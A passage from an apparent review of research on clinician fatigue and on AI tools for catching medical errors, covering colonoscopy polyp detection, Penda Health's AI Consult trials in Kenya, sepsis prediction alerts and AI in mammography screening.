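That ratio probably overstates the effect, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that best separated high from low error rates in the same data. They also did not account for shift length, so 60 scans count the same whether a radiologist read them in six hours or twelve. However, they suspect that busy shifts contained more simple scans. If so, the effect of workload on scans of equal difficulty would be larger than the reported effect. Radiology Business describes a similar result at another institution, where residents' odds of missing something were nearly three times as high on busier shifts.

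The only large randomised trial found no decline in detection within a reading session. In the English breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a trial with over a million women, in which readers went through the mammograms in batches of about 35. In half of the pairs, both readers used the same order, so any loss of alertness would affect their readings of the same women. In the other half, one reader went through the batch backwards. If attention fades, the pairs using opposite orders should find more cancers. Their odds of finding a cancer were almost identical to those of pairs using the same order, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers became more selective as the batch went on, recalling fewer women for further tests.

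The trial is strong evidence about a batch of 35 images, but it does not show what happens in the eleventh hour of a shift. Two smaller studies of whole shifts also found little difference between them. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen and colleagues) compared errors in 1,006 bone X-rays and found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports slightly fewer corrections to emergency reports at night than by day. Night staff wrote about 20 reports an hour, against 26 by day, and had 24 hours of rest before each night shift. Rest and a lighter workload may have prevented the decline seen elsewhere.

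Tired readers can also raise more false alarms. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study in which less experienced radiologists recalled more women later in the day when they read three-dimensional screening mammograms, which take more effort. Radiologists with more than five years of experience showed no such increase. According to AuntMinnie's *Could DBT help with caseload-related fatigue during pandemic?*, the time-of-day effect shrank when radiologists had fewer mammograms to read during the COVID-19 pandemic. This suggests that workload was at least part of the cause.

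Except for the experiments and the screening trial, these studies are observational, so differences between the patients seen at different times (case mix) can be mistaken for effects of fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton give the example of British hospitals, where patients admitted at weekends were more likely to die. A major reason was that they were more seriously ill, but the UK government used the figures to argue for seven-day working. Similarly, a radiologist who makes more errors at the end of a shift may be more tired or may have received harder scans.

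### Polyp detection by time of day

The adenoma detection rate is a simple measure of missed findings in colonoscopy. It is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that each percentage-point increase in the rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing before the next scheduled colonoscopy. A fall of even a few points in the afternoon could therefore harm patients.

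Studies disagree about whether detection falls over the workday. Lu and colleagues cite one in which endoscopists who worked all day had a detection rate of 26.1% in the morning and 21.0% in the afternoon. In another, polyp detection fell by 4.6% with each hour of the day. However, Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) reports on 76,445 colonoscopies by 126 specialists at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, where detection was not linked to the time of day or to three other measures of fatigue. A British study, *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday*, found no decline even in evening sessions. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites a study of over 100,000 screening colonoscopies in which afternoon procedures were 1.14 times as likely to find advanced growths.

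Work schedules may explain some of the disagreement. In the study that found a fall from 26.1% to 21.0%, the afternoon decline disappeared when endoscopists worked only half a day. Fatigue explains this better than a difference between morning and afternoon patients does, although half-day and full-day endoscopists could also have had different patients.

Case mix is a problem in these data because older patients and men have more adenomas, and a poorly cleaned bowel can hide them. At the hospital Lu and colleagues studied, 64% of patients in earlier sessions had come for screening, compared with 56% in later ones, and the later patients were on average a year and a half younger. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

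### Recognising fatigue in clinical notes

Time of day and shift length are crude measures of tiredness, since doctors can differ in how tired they are at the same hour. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, looked for signs of tiredness in emergency doctors' notes. They had no record of how tired each doctor felt, so, using 129,228 visits, they trained a model to predict from a note whether the doctor had worked on at least five of the previous seven days.

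The model accurately identified notes by doctors with a heavy recent workload when tested on notes outside its training data. It also gave higher scores to notes from overnight shifts and from shifts with many patients, although it was not trained to predict either. This makes it more likely that the model had detected signs of fatigue rather than just the habits of certain doctors.

The researchers then compared the scores with decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. The yield of testing is the share of tests that find the condition. A low yield means that doctors sent many patients for stress tests or cardiac catheterisation (threading a tube into the heart's arteries) that did not benefit them. In the published version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), the yield was 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in predicted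 fatigue. A note one standard deviation above the average would typically score higher than about 84% of notes. If 10 of every 100 tests found a heart attack at the average score, about 8 would at that higher score.

The result concerns unproductive tests and does not count the heart attacks that doctors missed. Differences between patients could also explain some of it. Even an alert doctor might write a formulaic note about a low-risk patient with a routine complaint and order a test that comes back negative. Predicted fatigue was 12% higher in notes about Black patients and 21% higher in notes about Hispanic patients than in notes about White patients. Both differences were larger than the one between night and day. Doctors may have paid these patients less attention, or the notes may have differed for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

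Notes written by LLMs had 17% higher predicted fatigue than those written by doctors. LLMs do not get tired, but they write by predicting likely words, and Hsu and colleagues found that tired doctors also write more predictable notes. The fatigue-prediction model therefore detects a style of writing that can have causes other than fatigue, which limits its use for monitoring doctors. The doctors' notes date from 2010 to 2012 and come from one academic medical centre, according to *AI spots physician fatigue in clinical notes* in Becker's Hospital Review. In a hospital where an AI scribe drafts the notes, their wording would reveal much less about the doctor.

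### Whether AI removes the late-day decline

AI can raise the detection rate at all hours without specifically offsetting fatigue. To show that it makes up for fatigue, a study needs four groups of patients, seen early or late and with or without AI, and a larger gain from AI among those seen late. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by the time of day*, compared only two groups, both with AI. They found adenomas in 36% of morning colonoscopies and 35% of afternoon ones, and concluded that AI could eliminate the effect of afternoon fatigue. But they had no unassisted colonoscopies for comparison, so they could not know whether detection would have fallen in the afternoon without AI.

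The evidence that AI generally improves adenoma detection during colonoscopy is fairly strong. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and found that several products raised the detection rate. The three best-supported products raised it by 15% to 26% in relative terms. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, tested AI in routine care at US veterans' hospitals. The rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites randomly chosen to receive the devices and fell slightly at the others. Some trials found no benefit. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the rates were 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without. ReachMD's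 *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports a similar result from Germany.

Three studies give adenoma detection rates for all four groups. Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials in Wuhan, China, with 1,780 patients, comparing the first hours of the morning and afternoon sessions with the later hours of each. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures before and after noon in 795 patients at four Danish hospitals that alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal to compare each endoscopist's first three procedures of the day with the later ones.

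| Place | Early, without AI | Early, with AI | Late, without AI | Late, with AI | Gain from AI, early | Gain from AI, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 13.7% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 22.1% | 9.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Denmark | 46.7% | 57.7% | 46.3% | 61.9% | 11.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Montreal | 39.4% | 49.9% | 40.9% | 39.9% | 10.5 points | −1.0 points |

Only the Wuhan results fit the idea that AI makes up for fatigue. The Danish endoscopists did not get worse after noon, so there was no decline for AI to offset, and the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. In Montreal, unassisted detection was also stable, but the benefit of AI disappeared later in the day. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance alone would produce a difference in gains as large as Wuhan's a few times in 100, and one as large as Montreal's about six times in 100.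 The Wuhan and Montreal results therefore conflict, and neither is strong enough to outweigh the other.

The Wuhan result also depends on which software the endoscopists used. One system marked suspected polyps on the screen, and another warned the endoscopist when the camera was moving too fast or had slipped past part of the bowel. With the polyp marker alone, detection still fell from 25.3% in early sessions to 14.7% in late ones, while with the speed monitor alone it stayed at about 20%. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that the late decline in Wuhan came more from haste than from failing to notice polyps in view. The unassisted late rate of 5.7% is based on only 15 patients with adenomas. The study randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI, but not to early or late sessions.

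Huang and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue explains the Montreal result, but this is a guess, because they did not measure how endoscopists reacted to individual alerts. False alerts are common, however. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* that their software marked at least one suspected polyp in each of the 511 patients who had none. The endoscopists could see the marks for 267 of these patients and correctly dismissed every mark. Half of the endoscopists surveyed in the US veterans' study thought the AI gave too many false alerts, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from GI & Hepatology News.

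Zhang and colleagues also show that findings about fatigue depend heavily on when endoscopists are assumed to be tired. In their randomised trial of 1,293 patients in China, experts reviewed videos of the procedures and counted the polyps the endoscopists had missed.

| Time of day | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00–10:00 | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| 10:00–12:00 | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| 12:00–14:00 | 31.8% | 10.6% |
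| 14:00–16:00 | 26.2% | 16.4% |

AI reduced missed polyps at every hour, and most of all between 10:00 and 12:00. The researchers call this the most tiring period and conclude that AI partly offset fatigue. But unassisted endoscopists missed the fewest polyps in the last two hours of the day, when AI also helped least. If fatigue instead builds up until the afternoon, the same data would support the opposite conclusion.

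AI can keep the detection rate steady through the day without raising it overall. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on the Adenoma Detection Rate throughout the Day* (2023) analysed 303 colonoscopies and found that detection declined during the day only in those without AI. But the overall detection rate was 39% with AI and 43% without it, a difference that was not significant. Comparisons with unassisted work could also overstate AI's benefit if endoscopists who use it regularly lose some of their own skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) discusses this possibility.

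These colonoscopy studies all use time of day or the order of patients as a proxy for fatigue. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, which reports on two endoscopists, recommends measuring fatigue with independent tools. A more convincing trial would measure fatigue this way and randomly assign patients both to a time of day and to colonoscopy with or without AI.

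In radiology, AI may catch what a tired reader overlooks and also change the conditions that cause misses. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect that if AI removed the obviously normal scans, a larger share of the remaining scans would show disease, and readers might miss less of it because they would expect to find something. But a full day of difficult scans could also tire them more. If AI instead marked suspicious areas, false marks would interrupt readers and might lead to more false alarms.

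Hospitals can also reduce fatigue itself. Lu and colleagues cite endoscopy units where the decline disappeared with three-hour shifts, 45 minutes for each colonoscopy, or a limit of six patients in four hours. They turned to AI because they consider such schedules impractical for many hospitals with heavy workloads.

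## AI that checks patient records and decisions during care

The software that marks polyps looks for one kind of finding in one procedure, but a tool that checks for errors in general practice has to cover almost any illness and find the error before the patient goes home. LLMs make this possible because they can read a clinician's free-text notes. One of the best-studied examples is AI Consult, built by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Hospitals have used narrower tools for longer, especially to warn of sepsis, and many of these raised false alarms so often that staff stopped responding.

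### How AI Consult checks a visit

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship, and who often has no senior colleague to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool checks the officer's work:

1. The clinician fills in one of five parts of the electronic record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on to another.
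2. The record system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI. It adds instructions that summarise clinical guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of problems that deserve each colour of alert.
3. Within about three seconds, the LLM returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for dangers to the patient, opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
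5. The clinician changes the entry, which starts a new check, or leaves it as it is.

The clinician makes every decision, even after a red alert. In a case from Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool issued a yellow alert for his fast heart rate, with a suggestion to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

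### Why background checks replaced a button

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits, which Korom and colleagues attributed to the interruption. A button is also a weak safety net because clinicians are least likely to ask for help when they don't know they have missed something. The second version, introduced in January 2025, therefore checks every visit automatically.

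Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Checking after each part of the record lets the clinician change the plan before that conversation.

Penda sets the alert thresholds by rewriting the LLM's instructions and examples, since there is no numerical score to adjust. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. The LLM's requests were reasonable, but Penda's clinicians would have had to drastically change how they took notes to meet them all, so Penda loosened this threshold. It also stopped the LLM from recommending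 tests that the clinics could not do.

Small design faults also caused unnecessary alerts or delays. In one early build, acknowledging a red alert counted as finishing a section, which started another check and often produced another pop-up. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was still coming.

The advice can also be harmful. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the first version found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that rate had applied to the audited cases, the chance of finding none would have been about 3 in 10,000, so the two reviews probably judged harm by different standards. Of the 115 harmful recommendations,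 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool also led clinicians to remove all the risk from their original notes in 118 cases, so in this sample it protected not many more patients than it may have endangered.

### The 2025 study of clinical errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the start and were not included. As a result, 57 had the tool and 49 did not, and the two groups were spread slightly differently across the clinics. Korom and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared the groups in a study funded by OpenAI. They report 39,849 visits, although the group totals in the paper add up to 39,579.

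For the clinicians without access, AI Consult ran silently, so the researchers could count the alerts that they would have received.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives results for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

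| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors with AI | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Errors remained common even with AI. The published figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it. For treatment errors, the rates were about 57% and 49%.

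Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes more than better care. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. A fuller note can make the same decision look better justified. History-taking improved most, and it also depends most on what the clinician writes down. However, the AI group prescribed the wrong medicine less often, which longer notes do not easily explain. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but they did not know which group they were rating, so their disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

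The effect also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their rates compared with those of others. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. During the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6% and treatment errors by only 4%, and both reductions could have been due to chance. The reductions of 16% and 13% are therefore the combined effect of the software and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it.

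Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check of any part of the record fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians were avoiding problems before the tool flagged them, although they may partly have learned what to write in a note to avoid alerts. The study did not test how they would perform if Penda took the tool away, so it cannot rule out deskilling.

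Visits with a green result can still contain errors. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits, whatever the colour.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Visits took longer with AI, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

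### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. It randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

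The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means the risk was about 23% lower with AI. The interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

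The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted figure favours AI. This can happen when clinics supply different shares of the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. The following invented numbers show how this kind of imbalance can reverse a result.

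| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of the patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failure is more common. Adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic. The adjusted result is the better guide here, but it depends on a statistical model and on fewer than 200 failures. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

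The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated about 92% of them as definitely (49%) or mostly (42%) safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Some clinicians had good reasons to override an alert. In the 2025 survey, one complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But the panel thought most of the alerts in the trial were appropriate, so such cases can explain only a small part of the unjustified responses.

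### Why better decisions did not show up as better outcomes

In a separate review of 2,000 records from the trial, physicians gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who used AI. Several factors could explain why treatment failures did not clearly fall.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers assumed that AI would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need at least 40,000 patients to reliably detect a 23% reduction. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it would need more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in rarer events, such as hospital admission and death.

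Many errors also have no effect within 14 days. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up even with the wrong treatment. Other errors take longer to cause harm. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, he might have seemed well two weeks later, in which case the trial would have counted his treatment as a success.

Clinicians also acted on the advice only some of the time. Unlike in the 2025 study, Penda offered no incentives to use the tool during the trial. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI took over three minutes longer than those without it, and apparently spent much of that extra time dealing with alerts.

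The two groups may have been more alike than the researchers intended, because they worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI had probably just spent eleven weeks using it.

Outcome measures can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient with a cold may be satisfied with an unnecessary antibiotic and may look for one elsewhere if the clinician refuses.

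Decisions may have improved less than the notes did. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition, though some of these comparisons had small numbers. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM. The two studies give good evidence that AI Consult improves records and fair evidence that it improves some decisions. A benefit to patients' health is plausible but unproven, and the trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely.

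### The Epic Sepsis Model and alert fatigue

Errors are common at Penda, so an alert there has a good chance of pointing to a real problem. Sepsis occurs in only about 3% of hospital visits, so most sepsis alerts are false unless the specificity is very high.

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses its own alert threshold. Researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that they found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged nearly one in five patients, but only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients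 who had sepsis.

One reason was that Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in which using only scores from before treatment began lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers two emergency departments in 2023, reports a median warning time of zero minutes.

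Alert fatigue makes such a tool even less useful, and it is hard to avoid when a nurse who dismisses an alert is right about seven times out of eight. The share of patients with sepsis who benefit from the alerts is:

Share helped = sensitivity × share of correct alerts that staff act on

If a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and staff act on half of those alerts, it helps only 40% of those with sepsis. The response can be much lower in practice. Staff at one large health system acknowledged just 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

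### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

Clinicians responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 82% of patients with sepsis. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. The version described in the paper gave an alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared. It also accounted for other illnesses that can look like sepsis, which reduced false alarms.

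The best-known TREWS study, published in 2022, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. Physician's Weekly reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% lower in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. These figures imply that roughly 14% of those patients died, compared with roughly 18% of the others.

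TREWS had flagged every patient in the analysis, so the study did not compare care with and without the software. The researchers also did not randomly assign patients to receive a prompt response. Clinicians may have been slower when a ward was overloaded or when the signs of sepsis were unclear, and either could raise the risk of death on its own. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they could not adjust for everything that affects how quickly a doctor responds. The study supports answering alerts promptly, but it is weaker evidence that installing the software saves lives.

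The reason staff took TREWS more seriously than Epic's alerts is also unclear. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their data, targets and support from hospitals. More accurate alerts probably helped too. However, the 38% for TREWS and the 12% for Epic are not directly comparable, because the clinicians who received the TREWS alerts also decided whether they were correct.

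### What a lower threshold costs

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

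The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model would have caught about 42% of all cases there.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, where 2.9% of 198,494 visits involved sepsis. The table scales their results to 10,000 visits to show what a hospital gains and loses by changing the threshold.

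| | Lower threshold (score of 9) | Higher threshold (60% sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 242 | 176 |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 52 | 118 |
| Patients flagged by mistake | About 1,880 | About 700 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 11% | 20% |

The lower threshold finds 66 more patients with sepsis but produces about 1,180 more false alarms, or 18 for each additional patient found. It also gives earlier warnings, as Epic pointed out to Becker's Hospital Review, because a rising score reaches a low threshold sooner. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on what staff have to do after an alert. Finding one more case of sepsis may justify 18 quick checks on patients, but it might not justify 18 unnecessary courses of antibiotics.

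Alert fatigue can cancel out the gain from a lower alert threshold. Suppose staff act on 80% of correct alerts at the higher threshold, and 48% of patients with sepsis benefit. At the lower threshold, staff would have to act on at least 58% of correct alerts to help as many patients. If the additional false alarms led them to act on a smaller share, the lower threshold would help fewer patients.

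These figures count each patient once, but staff may see repeated alerts for the same patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays. They found 6 false alarms for every correct one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they checked the scores hour by hour and counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours.

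Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this after finding that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced alerts, although most of the remaining ones were false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, however, an eight-hour pause lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct alert. They had not trained the model on local data, so a hospital that had might see a smaller drop. Penda's yellow bell is a gentler way to reduce interruptions because it keeps the warning available without stopping the clinician's work.

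### Sepsis alerts in 2025 and 2026

Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of Epic's model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. When a 2026 review criticised Epic's prediction tools, the company told the journalist Vaidya that most of the studies reviewed had tested its first-generation models. This is a fair defence of the newer model, but it does not help patients in hospitals that still use the older one.

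Evidence that sepsis alerts save lives is encouraging but not conclusive. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. Dutta and colleagues note that comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces an alert can mislead, because if the alert leads doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls even if the alert saves no lives. They raise this concern about a study that reported 44% lower odds of death with Epic's first model.

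Randomised trials avoid this problem when they follow everyone in both groups, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured the effect on care or on patients, and only one was randomised. In that trial, at a hospital in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the AI alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether alerts from Epic's second model reduce deaths.

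## AI that looks for missed findings in medical images

A scan does not change after it is taken, so a second reader can examine the same image as the first. Many European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. AI can analyse a scan before, during or after the radiologist's reading, and the timing affects which errors it can prevent or cause.

### Three ways to add AI to image reading

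| Workflow | What the radiologist sees before deciding | How AI can prevent a miss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the image first | The scan with suspicious areas marked | The marks draw attention to them | The radiologist may search less carefully elsewhere |
| AI replaces one of two readers | The scan alone | If AI and radiologist disagree, other people decide | Fewer people look at most scans |
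| AI reads silently as a safety net | The scan alone | A warning appears if the radiologist calls a suspicious scan normal | The warnings save no reading time |

The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists three main ways to use AI: as an independent second reader, as a source of marks shown to both radiologists, and for triage, in which the AI's score determines how many people read each scan. Hospitals can combine triage with the other two.

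Replacing one of the two readers with AI saves the most work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) cites a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests. Arbitration, the extra reading that settles disagreements, offsets some of this saving. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured this using past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's AI and had 22 mammogram readers arbitrate in pairs, as they would in practice.

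AI plus one person was about as accurate as two people, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers also counted cancers found up to 39 months later. People had to do 46% fewer first and second readings, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and by 142% at the other, which normally arbitrates only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the net saving in time is about 40%.

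*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran the same AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because of distribution shift.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues tested an AI safety net in the German mammography screening programme for women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women. They could use their ordinary software or a viewer with two AI functions, made by the company Vara.

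The first is a "normal" label, which appears in the radiologist's list of scans before reading starts. Vara tuned the model for high sensitivity so that few scans with cancer would be labeled normal. In the group read with AI, 59% of scans had the label. Radiologists still read these scans, but spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds for scans without a label or warning.

Vara's safety net stays hidden until the radiologist has made a decision. If the radiologist calls a scan normal and the AI rates it as highly suspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist changes or keeps the decision. Vara tuned this model for high specificity to limit false alarms.

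| Step | Number of women |
|---|---|
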